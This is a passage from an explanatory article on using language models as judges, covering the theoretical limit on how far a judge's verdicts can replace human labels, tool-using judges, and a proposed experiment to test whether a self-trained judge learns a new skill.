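The usual correction combines many judge verdicts with a few true labels. For instance, suppose the judge accepts 84% of a million answers. People check 500 of them and find that the judge's acceptance rate on those is 5 percentage points higher than the share that are correct, so the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers in the full million is 79%. Adding more judge verdicts makes the 84% more precise, but the 5-point correction is still estimated from 500 human checks.

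The theorem says how much such a correction can save. Let b be the share of answers the model gets right, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, the judge makes the true labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time but no more often than b, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The labels are then worth at most twice as many, so a developer who needed 1,000 true labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

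High agreement doesn't prevent this, because a judge can often agree with the truth and still provide little information. The table shows this for three hypothetical judges of a model that is right 90% of the time. All three agree with the truth on 90% of the answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
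| Misses half of the errors | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| Catches every error | 89% | 0% | 44% |

The first judge looks as accurate as the others but saves no labels. Even the third, which catches every error, doesn't halve the number of labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. Yes-or-no verdicts less than doubled the effective number of labels in every case except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU the benefit was often far smaller. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat, and the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B, which is about 5% less accurate. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit on this kind of correction rises from two to four.

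The theorem assumes that developers choose the answers to label at random and that judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier or there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. Constructed pairs are meant to supply such data cheaply. Whether they supply the right kind remains open, so the theorem doesn't rule out a self-taught judge that outperforms the model it grades.

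A weak judge may help a policy improve, but the developer will still need many true labels to measure how much. Reusing old labels is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction estimated for one model may not hold equally well for another, which makes comparisons between models especially unreliable.

### Giving the judge tools

A judge that runs a program can check things it couldn't work out by reasoning alone. It can execute code on test inputs, count the characters in an advertisement, or look up an election result. Looking up facts matters because checking from memory helps least with trivia.

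The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that carry out explicit checks from passive ones, which base their verdict on an answer and a fixed context. Xu, Chen and colleagues combine tools with training in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Zhou cites their judges, which execute checks, as a way forward when a judge cannot solve problems well enough on its own.

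Tools bring in information that neither the judge nor the policy had, so the sceptics' argument about self-training doesn't apply to them. But the judge still has to decide what to check. If it chooses a mistaken test, like the one in EvalPlanner's plan for nested parentheses, running that test would fail a correct program. Tools also can't determine which of two travel blog posts is better.

### An experiment that could settle it

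In one of the 2026 experiments that seem to show a weak judge improving a stronger policy, the judge was smaller than the policy but much better at the task. Zhou used Qwen3-4B as the blind judge for Gemma-3-12B, which has three times as many parameters. With its reasoning turned on, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy got only about a quarter right in the format Zhou required. In the one run that Zhou checked on the full test set, the judge accepted only 0.5–0.7% of wrong answers, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed at zero.

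The Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer, because the policy overtook its frozen judge for a while before losing accuracy. But the judge didn't learn, and the policy may have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

One could test whether a judge has gained a new ability by using problems that have known answers and that the seed model fails in all of 64 attempts. A stronger model would supply right and wrong solutions, so that the errors are natural rather than planted by the seed. The seed would judge these pairs under the best conditions available, with each pair shown in both orders, a prompt to solve the problem first, and a vote over 64 reasoning traces. It would then train itself on pairs from other problems and take the same test again.

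Suppose the seed model scores 53% with a single trace and 60% with voting. If the trained judge scores 60% with a single trace and no higher with voting, training has probably just made an ability the seed already had easier to use. If it scores 75%, that explanation doesn't account for the result. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would be about three points, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

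A test of the judge should require it to give a verdict, name the first faulty step and say what that step should have been. A guessed verdict is right half the time, and a judge that picked at random from 20 steps would name the right one at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. A correct replacement for the step is much harder to guess.

Training two more copies of the seed would help explain any gain. One copy could train on the same pairs with shuffled labels, to show how much of the gain comes from practice with the format. Song and colleagues saw this effect in two of their models, which improved by more than filtering could explain because they had learned to present answers in the required format. The other copy could train on natural errors labelled with gold answers. If that copy passes the test and the self-taught judge fails it, the seed could learn the skill, but its own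 pairs lacked the information required to learn it.
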